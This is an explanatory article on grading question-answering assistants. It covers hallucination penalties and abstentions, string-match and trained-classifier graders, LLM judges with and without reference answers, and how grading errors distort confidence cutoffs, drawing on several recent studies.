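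In a reply published in *The Conversation* in September 2025, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected to the remedy, arguing that people would soon abandon a chatbot that declined, say, 30% of their questions. This may well be true of a general chatbot, but it is less of a problem for a help assistant that can pass declined questions to a person.

Artificial Analysis now includes hallucination in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has 5%. These weights don't favor guessing for a strong model, even though accuracy counts twice as much. An extra guess raises the combined score only if its chance of being right exceeds 1/(3 − 2*c* − *h*), where *c* is accuracy and *h* is the hallucination rate. For Claude Opus 5.5, that threshold is about 83%. It is high because the model gets so few questions wrong or unanswered that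 each additional wrong answer raises its hallucination rate a lot.

### When the grader misreads a refusal

Plain accuracy is the same whether the grader marks an answer "incorrect" or "not attempted". With a penalty, confusing the two changes that answer's score by *p* points. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers give a made-up reason for not knowing, such as "the Business plan has no upload limit" when there is one, and the grader accepts them as abstentions. The average score, out of 100, will be 2 points too high at *p* = 1 and 18 points too high at *p* = 9. A grader that marks honest but roundabout refusals as wrong lowers the score by the same amount per answer.

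According to Ko and colleagues, invented reasons count as wrong answers, but the grading prompt published by Jackson and colleagues doesn't cover them. The prompt uses "not attempted" only when a model refuses, leaves out the answer, says it doesn't know or asks for more context. Its only worked example shows a different problem. A model is asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and it replies that it isn't aware, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Ginet, and the prompt counts the response as not attempted.

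OpenAI's SimpleQA prompt is stricter about lists of guesses, but it also counts some hedged answers as correct. For a question about Obama's daughters, it accepts "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure". Naming only Malia is graded "incorrect", while naming Malia and saying you don't know the other is graded "not attempted". Under these rules, a hedged guess can be graded correct or incorrect. Under Jackson and colleagues' rule, a model that begins with "I don't know" gets no point if its guess is right and no penalty if it is wrong.

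That is reasonable for measuring what a model knows, but whether it suits an application depends on what the user will do next. A support agent who reads two possible causes of a fault can check both, so the answer is nearly as good as an abstention and perhaps better. A customer who reads "I'm not certain, but I think the Business plan includes SSO" may buy the plan, so the grader should mark that answer by whether the claim is true.

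Some refusals deserve full marks. The reference should call for an abstention when the help pages don't contain the answer. If the question is ambiguous, the best response is often to ask for clarification. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) introduces 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. On the last kind, the paper's LLM judge marks a request for clarification correct and any specific answer incorrect. If a customer asks how many people can use the product, "Which plan are you on?" is the right reply, but neither OpenAI's grader nor Jackson and colleagues' would give it any points.

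### Choosing the penalty from the costs

The owner of an application can work out *p* from two costs. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of referring the question to a person, and treat a correct answer as free. If the assistant is right with probability *q*, answering costs (1 − *q*)*W* on average and referring costs *R*. Answering is cheaper when *q* is greater than 1 − *R*/*W*. This equals the limit *p*/(1 + *p*) when

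$$p = \frac{W}{R} - 1$$

If a referral costs the help assistant's company $5 and a wrong answer costs $50 in refunds and lost customers, *p* is 9 and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. *R* should include the cost of the customer's wait and of staff mistakes. If staff get 2% of referred questions wrong, that adds $1 to the average cost of a referral, and *p* falls to about 7.3.

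Here are two versions of the assistant on the same 1,000 questions, with the original costs:

| | Correct | Wrong | Referred | Accuracy | Score at *p* = 9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 850 | 100 | 50 | 85% | −5 | $5,250 |
| Version B | 700 | 20 | 280 | 70% | 52 | $2,400 |
| No assistant | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | $5,000 |

Version A is much more accurate, but it costs more than having no assistant at all. Here, a score of zero means the application does no better than sending every question to a person.

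A 90% limit is harder to act on than to calculate, because the assistant needs a reliable estimate of its own chance of being right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that the models consistently overstated it. On Ko and colleagues' Korean questions, Google's Gemma 3-27B answered 28% correctly, and its stated confidence was off by 70 percentage points on average. Stated confidence can still help sort good answers from bad, especially when a question has only one answer. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, Goloburda and colleagues scored this sorting at 0.61 for questions with one answer and 0.26 for questions with several acceptable answers, averaged over five models.

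The company should therefore set the cutoff from a sample of answers that people have marked. If answers with a stated confidence of about 97% are right 90% of the time, the cutoff is 97%. Different topics may need different cutoffs, since a wrong price does more harm than a wrong estimate of how long an export takes.

Few companies know exactly what a wrong answer costs, but they may not need to. Versions A and B score the same when 850 − 100*p* = 700 − 20*p*, so *p* is about 1.9. If a referral costs $5, version B is the better choice when a wrong answer costs more than about $14.

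## One set of 998 answers under nine graders

A company that uses graded answers to set its assistant's confidence cutoff needs the grades to be right, but they depend heavily on the grader. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave the same 998 answers to nine graders and had people check the facts in 400 of them. Exact match rejected about four fifths of the correct answers. One trained classifier gave the wrong answers an average grade of 0.40 out of 1.

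### Three string rules

Exact match, token F1 and containment usually begin by lowercasing the reference and the candidate answer and deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the question is how much younger a woman was than her husband, and the reference is "30 years". The candidate answer "She was thirty years younger than him" is correct.

Exact match gives this answer 0, because the two strings differ.

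Containment checks whether the reference appears as an unbroken string inside the candidate. If the reference is "30 years", it would accept "She was 30 years younger than him", which exact match rejects, but it would reject the same sentence with "thirty years". It ignores the text around the match, so it would also accept "It was certainly not 30 years".

For token F1, the candidate has seven words, the reference has two, and they share only "years". Precision, the shared part of the candidate, is therefore 1/7, and recall, the shared part of the reference, is 1/2:

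$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{7} \cdot \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{7} + \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{9} \approx 0.22$$

The wrong answer "40 years" also shares one word with the reference, but it is only two words long. Its precision and recall are both 1/2, so its F1 is 0.50. Any cutoff between 0.22 and 0.50 would accept the wrong answer and reject the right one.

If a question has several references, each rule compares the candidate with all of them and keeps the best result, so adding references reduces false rejections.

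### How string matching became the standard

These rules made more sense for the tests that popularized them. *SQuAD* (2016) introduced a reading test whose answers are phrases from a given passage, so a good answer usually has the same words as the reference. Even there, people scored only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 against other people's answers. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

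Researchers kept the rules when they moved to open questions without a passage, such as those in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Language models answer these in their own words and often in full sentences. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how much this lowered scores on 301 of these questions and 12 systems. Two people judged each answer, using a search engine if they wanted, and a third settled disagreements. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% on exact match when given only the question, but the human judges found 71.4% of its answers correct.

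The rankings also changed with the grader. InstructGPT, prompted with 64 example questions and answers, ranked second to last by exact match (33.9%) and first by human judgment (75.8%). Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.23 between exact match and human judgment, and 0.37 between token F1 and human judgment. In *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs*, Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024) later used GPT-4 Turbo as an LLM judge on the same questions, and its ranking had a tau of 0.91 with the human ranking.

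Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. Half meant the same as the reference in different words. Another 21% were answers to questions that have many acceptable answers, and 15% gave more detail than the reference or less, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". For most of the remaining 14%, the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. For example, the listed answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche", when it should have been "Mestizos".

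A more flexible string rule fixes some of this. On an older test whose references are patterns that allow for variations in wording, Kamalloo and colleagues found that pattern matching ranked the systems in almost the same order as people did, although it still underestimated their accuracy by about 10 points. Somebody has to write the patterns, though, and plain string matching remained the usual method. In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) examined 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models, and 12 used exact match or F1.

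The string rules still agree poorly with human marks on answers from more recent models. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with human marks on 1,288 answers from eight models to questions about given passages. The correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best LLM judge. In one example, the reference is "EPA", and the answer "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)" fails exact match and gets an F1 of 0.4.

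The answers in Feng and colleagues' experiment come from EVOUNA, a collection that Wang, Cheng and colleagues built to test graders and described in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023). Five systems, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat, answered 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from the quiz collection TriviaQA, and the researchers marked all 24,790 answers by hand. They removed questions whose answers change over time and references that were garbled or didn't fit the question. They kept references that were only factually wrong and marked answers against them, so EVOUNA's labels record whether an answer agrees with the reference, not whether it is true. For example, one question asks whether *Star Wars* was a book or a movie first, and they kept the reference "film" although they list it as an error.

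By these labels, containment worked reasonably well as a grader in 2023. It almost never accepted an answer that people had rejected, though on Natural Questions it rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the language models' correct answers. GPT-3.5 as an LLM judge was no better overall. On Bing Chat's long answers to these questions, its verdicts matched people's 69.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for containment.

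### Two trained classifiers

BEM, short for BERT matching, is a small language model trained to decide whether one answer can replace another. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, trained it on 9,090 pairs of answers to SQuAD questions. For each pair, a person had judged whether the second answer gave at least as much information as the first, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading. The test is deliberately asymmetric, since a candidate may add a relevant detail to the reference but may not drop one. Token F1 treats added and dropped words alike. If the question asks what besides sunshine is typical of Southern California's weather and the reference is "infrequent rain", the answer "rain" gets 0.67 despite dropping "infrequent".

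BEM takes the question, the reference and the candidate, and returns a probability that the candidate is acceptable. On new pairs from SQuAD, its verdicts matched people's 90% of the time, against 76% for F1 with a cutoff of 0.5 and 83% for F1 with the best cutoff. It also depends less on having several references. When Bulian and colleagues used one reference per question instead of about three, the systems' F1 scores fell by about 7.5 points and their BEM scores by about 4.

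PEDANTS is smaller still, at 5 megabytes. Li and colleagues took its rules from the judges of American school quiz tournaments and the television show *Jeopardy!*. One rule accepts well-known aliases, another requires exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation, and a third allows extra detail that doesn't contradict anything.

PEDANTS first predicts the type of question (who, when, where and so on) and which rule applies. It then uses these predictions, the word overlap and the words themselves to decide whether the answer is correct, so answers with the same overlap can get different verdicts. "Joseph Biden" against "Joe Biden" has an F1 of 0.5, and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". PEDANTS should accept the first, because it is an alias, and reject the second, because the question asks when Biden took office.

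Li and colleagues trained PEDANTS on BEM's pairs and on examples that GPT-4 wrote and labeled. It marks 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor, while their GPT-4 judge took 140 minutes and cost $120. The tradeoff is a small vocabulary. If "chilly" isn't in it, PEDANTS can't match the word to "cold", which means much the same, and falls back on counting shared words.

### The marks

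Feng and colleagues chose their 998 answers so that about half were labelled incorrect in EVOUNA. They used the five graders already described, three LLM judges that saw the reference answers, and their own grader, FactForm. One of the three judges returned correct or incorrect, one chose from five marks, and one gave any score from 0 to 1. The LLM judges and FactForm all ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and their marks are averages of two runs.

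People then checked 400 answers: all 167 on which FactForm and at least one LLM judge clearly disagreed, and 233 drawn at random from the rest. The results give the random answers more weight so that the sample represents all 998. Two people looked up the facts for each answer without seeing the reference, and a third resolved their 44 disagreements. They found 272 answers correct and 112 wrong, and set aside 16 as abstentions or impossible to decide.

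The lenient error is the average mark a grader gave to wrong answers, and the strict error is the average amount by which its marks for correct answers fell short of 1. For a grader that gives only 0 or 1, these are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The balanced error is the average of the two errors, so a grader that accepts everything gets 0.5. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher mark than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

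| Grader | Balanced error | Lenient error | Strict error | Correct ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.416 | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.368 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.806 |
| BEM | 0.274 | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.241 | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.850 |
| Containment | 0.171 | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.829 |
| LLM judge, five marks | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.930 |
| LLM judge, any score | 0.116 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.921 |
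| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 0.112 | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.985 |

The string rules and the LLM judges are too strict, and BEM and PEDANTS are too lenient. FactForm errs about equally in both directions.

Containment needs no training, yet surprisingly it has a lower balanced error than either classifier. This is probably partly because BEM learned from phrases copied out of Wikipedia passages, where an extra detail is usually true, whereas a language model may have invented it. Bulian and colleagues had noticed that BEM generally accepts more specific answers, and Kamalloo and colleagues found that it accepted 18 of InstructGPT's 86 wrong answers for that reason. Containment also benefits from TriviaQA's long lists of aliases, which include misspellings. If a company has only one reference per question, containment is likely to reject more correct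 answers than it did here.

Token F1 looks better in the last column than in the first. It scores correct answers above wrong ones fairly often, but it scores long correct answers so low that its scores are useless as a measure of accuracy.

False acceptances and false rejections partly cancel in an average score, as they did for the help assistant's judge. At the error rates in the table, an application that answered 60% of questions correctly would score 63% under PEDANTS and 45% under containment, although PEDANTS has the higher balanced error. Evaluators who know a grader's error rates can correct the average, but the correction doesn't help a developer who wants to read the failures.

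### When the reference is at fault

Human fact-checkers found that about 30% of the answers labelled wrong in EVOUNA were correct, while only about 4% of those labelled right were wrong. Agreement with a reference was therefore strong evidence that an answer was true, but disagreement was much weaker evidence that it was false.

Some of the references were out of date. One system correctly answered that the largest city in Ohio is Columbus, but the reference list includes Cleveland and the misspelling "Clevelnad" but not Columbus. Other references were too narrow. For a question about where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, the list has only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, so the answer "Melbourne" failed. Exact match and the LLM judge that returns correct or incorrect both gave these two answers 0.

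These are hardly the judge's mistakes, since it was told to use only the references. Rewording its prompt would not help, though some judges override references they treat as wrong, which causes other problems. In Feng and colleagues' earlier tests on 624 answers, a judge of this kind wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A team that finds this pattern in its own results should check the references before changing the grader.

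### How FactForm marks an answer

FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference and looks for other evidence only when there is no match. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone. A second call condenses the retrieved passages into a short note, or reports that they don't settle the question. Neither call includes the candidate answer, so a wrong answer can't steer the search toward pages that seem to support it. FactForm uses the same note for every answer to that question.

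The LLM judge then receives the question, the references, the note and the candidate, and fills in a form with fixed options. It first records whether the candidate commits to one answer, and then how that answer compares with the references. If they don't match, it records whether the note supports or contradicts the answer. If the note is silent and the answer differs from every reference, it uses its own knowledge. A program turns the path through the form into a score:

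| Path through the form | Score | Share of answers | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference | 1 | 55% | 98% |
| No match, and the note supports it | 1 | 7% | 81% |
| No match, and the note contradicts it | 0 | 20% | 9% |
| Note silent, judge believes it correct | 0.75 | 2% | 95% |
| Note silent, judge believes it incorrect | 0 | 11% | 10% |
| Offers several answers | 0.25 | 2% | 69% |
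| Gives no answer | 0 | 1% | 27% |

A few rare paths, such as a partial answer with a silent note, get scores in between. If the judge finds a false statement about what the question asks, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The final mark is 90% this score and 10% the judge's estimate of how likely a careful fact-checker would be to accept the answer. The estimate helps to rank answers that took the same path.

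The answer "Columbus" differs from every reference, but the note supports it, so it scores 1. A note also led to a high score for a wrong answer about the Beaufort scale. The reference for a gale is force 8, but a loosely worded note said that gales cover forces 8 and 9, so "9" scored 0.98. The form also seems to treat several answers too harshly, because people found most of those responses correct.

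When Feng and colleagues gave the three LLM judges the same notes as FactForm, the judges' balanced errors fell to between 0.095 and 0.097, which closed about half the gap between them and FactForm. The rest of the gap seems to come from the form and from letting the judge use its own knowledge. Without any notes, FactForm still had a balanced error of 0.087.

There are good reasons to trust this result. Feng and colleagues froze the prompt and the score table before drawing the 998 answers, excluded every question used in development, and set the criteria for success in advance. But they had developed FactForm using other answers, many from EVOUNA, which gave it an advantage over BEM, which was trained on SQuAD. The sample also favors FactForm, which does best on answers that EVOUNA labels wrong. These make up about half the sample, compared with 10% to 35% of each system's answers in the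 full collection.

The result is also less clear when GPT-6.1 Terra replaces DeepSeek as the judge. On the 285 fact-checked answers that all four model-based graders scored, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071, compared with 0.050 or 0.051 for the reference-based judges, but the confidence intervals for these differences include zero. FactForm still ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than those judges did.

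FactForm costs about four times as much per answer as a plain LLM judge, but still only a third of a cent. A company whose references are complete and current may gain little from it. If false acceptances are the main worry, the judge that returns correct or incorrect is safer, with a lenient error of 0.027 against FactForm's 0.073. Developers of a help assistant would also have to search their own documentation instead of Wikipedia, and a stale page in that documentation could introduce errors into the note just as it does into a reference.

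### How strict marks spoil a confidence rule

Grading errors can also lead developers to the wrong decision about when an assistant should answer. Since models tend to overstate their confidence, developers may adjust it with a rule fitted to marked answers. They usually compare rules by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

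$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect rule scores 0, and one that always states 50% scores 0.25.

In their pilot study, Feng and colleagues had two models answer questions and state their confidence. They considered several rules, which were keeping the stated confidence, giving every answer the same constant, and applying two standard kinds of adjustment, some based on a model's internal probabilities. They used exact-match marks to fit the rules and choose the best one for each model and each source of questions. Then they tested the chosen rules on 141 other answers that people had marked.

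The chosen rules scored 0.239 Brier points better than the unadjusted confidence under exact match, but 0.103 points worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) under human grading of the same answers. With a cutoff of 80% confidence, the chosen rules let through 57 fewer correct answers per 100 answers and stopped 8 more wrong ones. A help assistant with such a rule would send customers to a person when its own answer was already correct.

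One correct answer, worded differently from the reference, shows how this happens. The model's stated confidence was 1.00, and an adjusted rule lowered it to 0.72. By the human mark, the squared error is 0 for the unadjusted confidence and 0.08 for the adjusted one. Exact match counts the answer as wrong, so the errors become 1.00 and 0.52, and the adjusted rule looks much better.

The same thing holds for any grader. For two rules *a* and *b*, the difference between their squared errors on one answer is

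$$(p_a - y)^2 - (p_b - y)^2 = p_a^2 - p_b^2 - 2y(p_a - p_b)$$

If the true outcome is *y* and the grader's mark is *s*, using *s* instead of *y* changes this difference by

$$-2(p_a - p_b)(s - y)$$

A false rejection makes *s* − *y* equal to −1, which always favors the rule with lower confidence in that answer, while a false acceptance favors the rule with higher confidence. Exact match rejected 48 of the pilot's 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all its errors favored lower confidence. The same number of errors, split between false rejections and false acceptances, could have done much less harm. A very lenient grader would instead favor rules that let an assistant give wrong answers with confidence.

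The size of the effect is uncertain, though the algebra holds. Feng and colleagues repeated the study on 255 new questions, this time choosing one rule for all the answers. Scoring by exact match again favored an adjusted rule, but by human marks that rule was only 0.017 worse than the unadjusted confidence, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060, which includes zero. The rules were much closer together than before. If abstentions count as failures, the difference is 0.051 and its interval excludes zero.

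There is also little evidence so far that the best grader leads to the best choice of rule. FactForm led to the right rule in both studies, but it had been developed partly on those answers. On the 998 new answers, with confidence ratings from a separate model, FactForm and six of the eight other graders led to the same rule, which was 0.002 worse than the best one by human marks. Only exact match and token F1 led to a much worse rule, 0.042 below the best, so for this decision, replacing those two graders mattered much more than choosing among the other seven.

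The formula also shows that human marks are most useful on answers where the two rules' confidence differs most, so a team choosing between the rules can start there. If both rules have the same confidence in an answer, the grader's mark on it can't affect the comparison. A team whose grader is as strict as exact match can check only the answers the grader rejected.

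## Finance questions marked by experts: grading with and without a reference answer

Feng and colleagues gave all their LLM judges the reference answers. References take time to write, and a company could skip them if a strong model could reliably judge answers without them. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this, mostly on finance questions. Without a reference, OpenAI's GPT-4o barely beat chance when judging answers to questions it could not answer correctly. When it also had an expert's answer, it agreed with the expert markers most of the time.

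### An hour per question

Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 80 two-part conversations (160 questions), with a full worked answer to each question. One conversation begins by asking how IFRS 16, an international accounting standard, treats short or low-value leases. In the second part, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, and wants to know what to record in her accounts for December 31, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so her expense for the nine months to December 31 is $7,875. She has paid only $3,000 of that, so she also records $4,875 as owed. An answer that gave the $3,000 payment as the year's expense would be wrong, even though it would read just as smoothly.

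Each question and its answer took about an hour to write, clean up and verify, but small errors remained. One published reference answer gives $183,160,000 divided by $550,750,000 as 33.24% instead of 33.26%. This error is harmless because the answer is then rounded to 33%.

Krumdick and colleagues added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test for which GPT-4 had written the reference answers. They found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 references and corrected them before using them. Because of a sign error, one gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when it is 3.

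Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response correct, incorrect or "not sure", and a mistake anywhere in the working made the whole response incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of responses for which the three marks produced no clear verdict, leaving 1,036.

### Five judges and five kinds of reference

Five of the six models then acted as judges. The smallest, Gemma 2 2B, could not keep to the required output format. Each judge graded every answer five times, and the majority verdict counted. The conditions differed in the reference the judge received: none, its own answer to the question, the expert's answer, a copy of the expert's answer that people had edited to make it wrong, or a reference taken at random from another question.

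The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human markers, separately for the questions the judge had itself answered correctly and those it had failed.

| Judge | Solved: no reference | Solved: own | Solved: expert's | Failed: no reference | Failed: own | Failed: expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
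| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o failed only about 60 of the 200 questions, so its three figures on the right have margins of about 0.14 either way, far smaller than the difference between 0.16 and 0.81. A large difference remained when the prompt was reworded, with kappas of 0.10 with no reference, 0.10 with GPT-4o's own and 0.67 with the expert's. Kappa is higher on the failed questions (0.81 against 0.59), but it depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. The F1 of GPT-4o's verdicts is about the same for both groups (0.84 and 0.86), so the higher kappa doesn't mean that it grades the failed questions better.

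Having the judge write its own reference answer first, as is often suggested, can't help on questions the judge gets wrong, because its reference will be wrong too. Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges the easier task of picking the correct one of two answers. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.86 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

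A reference answer also helped more than a bigger judge. Over all the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, a model small enough to run on a good desktop computer, had a kappa of 0.63 when given the expert's answers, while GPT-4o had 0.47 without them.

To compare kinds of reference, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and combined the verdicts of all five judges:

| Reference | Kappa |
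|---|---|
| The expert's | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which people had verified | 0.61 |
| From a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| The expert's, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The edited references did much more harm than the unrelated ones. A judge can presumably detect that a reference about annuities is irrelevant to a question about leases. An edited reference has the right subject and style, so the judge tends to rely on it and reject correct answers. The help assistant's January reference about SSO has the same problem, and the company would be better off grading that question without a reference.

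GPT-4o's verified answers worked nearly as well as references as the experts' own. A team can therefore have a model draft the references and ask an expert to check them, which should take much less than an hour per answer. The comparison leaves out the questions GPT-4o got wrong, and an expert still has to write the answers to those.

The human markers also had the expert's answer, and were told to mark as if it was right even when they spotted an error in it. The right-hand column therefore overstates the reference-based judges' accuracy, because part of the agreement comes from the judges and the markers using the same answer key. A reference-based judge rejected about a fifth of the answers that Feng and colleagues' fact-checkers, who had no reference answers, marked correct.

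### Answer matching in place of multiple choice

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of reference-based judging as an alternative to multiple-choice tests. Many tests of language models are multiple choice because a program can mark them without error. But a model that picks the correct answer from a list may not be able to produce it without one, and users of a real application don't supply a list. Chandak and colleagues instead give the model only the question and ask a second model whether its free-form answer matches the correct option, a method they call answer matching.

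To measure how much the options give away, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

| Test | Score from guessing | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to make MMLU harder, but these seem to be easy to tell from the right one. TruthfulQA's second version was meant to fix a flaw in the first, after other researchers found that picking the odd one out scored well. These scores show how well a model can do from the options alone when it is trained to. A model that also sees the question may not use the same clues, and without that training Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options.

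Chandak and colleagues compared ways of grading on the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The answers are numbers or formulas, which a rule-based program can reliably compare with the reference, so they treated the program's verdicts as correct. They tested only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured agreement with Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa.

| Method | Scott's pi |
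|---|---|
| Choose the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Accept or reject each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, no reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as judge, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, with the reference | 0.98 |

DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the small Qwen model that beat it once the small model had the reference. For the multiple-choice figures, a low pi means that success with the options is a poor predictor of success without them. It doesn't mean that anyone marked the model wrongly, because the model answers a different question when it has the options. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer by itself.

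Accepting or rejecting each option separately gave the model an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model got right (pi = 0.43), which a comparison of the totals alone would not show.

Most applications return sentences, and no rule-based program can determine whether those are correct. Chandak and colleagues therefore marked 800 responses by hand, using web search and calculators and spending more than a minute on each. The responses came from four leading models answering questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They kept the questions that had one right answer and that two people considered specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Even Qwen3-4B, when given the reference answer, agreed with a person almost as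 closely as two people agreed with each other. Much larger models grading without it did clearly worse. More than 80% of the errors by DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini came from accepting wrong answers.

The change of method also changed how the models ranked. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose when they had to answer without being given options, while WizardLM 2 and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 fell. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers had tuned the first two for chat, where users don't supply options. On GPQA-Diamond, all the models scored more than 20% lower without the options, and the best reached about 60%, so models can still have room to improve on a test that looks nearly solved as multiple choice.

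Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even though it needs an extra model to mark the answers, and it cost less with Llama 4 Scout as the judge. Most of the money goes on generating the answers, and models write longer ones when they are given options. They tend to solve the problem without using the options first. If their result isn't on the list, they start again or work through the options one by one.

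### Why comparing is easier than solving

A judge with the reference answer for Abigail's lease only has to check whether the candidate arrives at $7,875, while a judge without it has to know the accounting rule and do the calculation. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with a simple model in which a reference-free judge works out its own answer and accepts the candidate only if the two match.

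Let *c* be the chance that the judge's own answer is right. Let *ρ* be the chance that, when the candidate is wrong, the judge makes the same mistake. The judge's sensitivity is then *c* and its specificity is 1 − *ρ*, and their average is

$$\frac{1 + c - \rho}{2}$$

An average of 0.5 is chance level, so the judge is useful only if *c* is greater than *ρ*. If a question has *k* possible answers and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, *ρ* is (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). A judge that solves 60% of four-option questions will accept 60% of the correct answers and 13% of the wrong ones. A judge that solves 25% of them will accept 25% of both, so its verdicts don't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

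Free-form answers can be wrong in so many ways that two independent mistakes seldom coincide, so *ρ* should be close to zero. But models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes. If the judge shares half of the candidate's errors, the average for a judge that solves 60% of the questions falls from 0.80 to 0.55.

The model fits GPT-4o's near-chance verdicts on the questions GPT-4o had failed, where *c* is zero. It fits less well on the questions GPT-4o had solved, where it predicts near-perfect grading but kappa was only 0.46. *S2J* (2025) reports the same gap for other language models. Better solvers are better judges, but they also misjudge answers to questions they can solve.

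The model also predicts that a reference-free judge will err mostly by rejecting correct free answers, but Chandak and colleagues found that such judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. This is probably because judges often accept an answer that looks plausible without solving the question themselves.

Other studies point to the same leniency. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give credit for wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and on a sample with human marks the new verdicts were generally better. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes a similar pattern in programming lessons. Fourteen models checked AI-written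 feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, and most of the models approved nearly all of the feedback, whether or not it was correct.

Chen and colleagues also show how a useless judge can look competent. A judge could accept every answer to questions that seem easy and reject every answer to questions that seem hard. Because applications get easy questions right more often, its verdicts would agree with the correct ones more often than chance, even though it never reads the answers. A team can test for this by collecting a right and a wrong answer to each of many questions and checking whether the judge tells them apart. The team should give this result more weight than overall agreement.

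### Have newer models closed the gap?

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek v3 from the end of that year. Models have since become much better at answering questions, so if grading an answer depends on being able to solve the question, newer models should need reference answers less. This seems to be true for questions they can easily answer.

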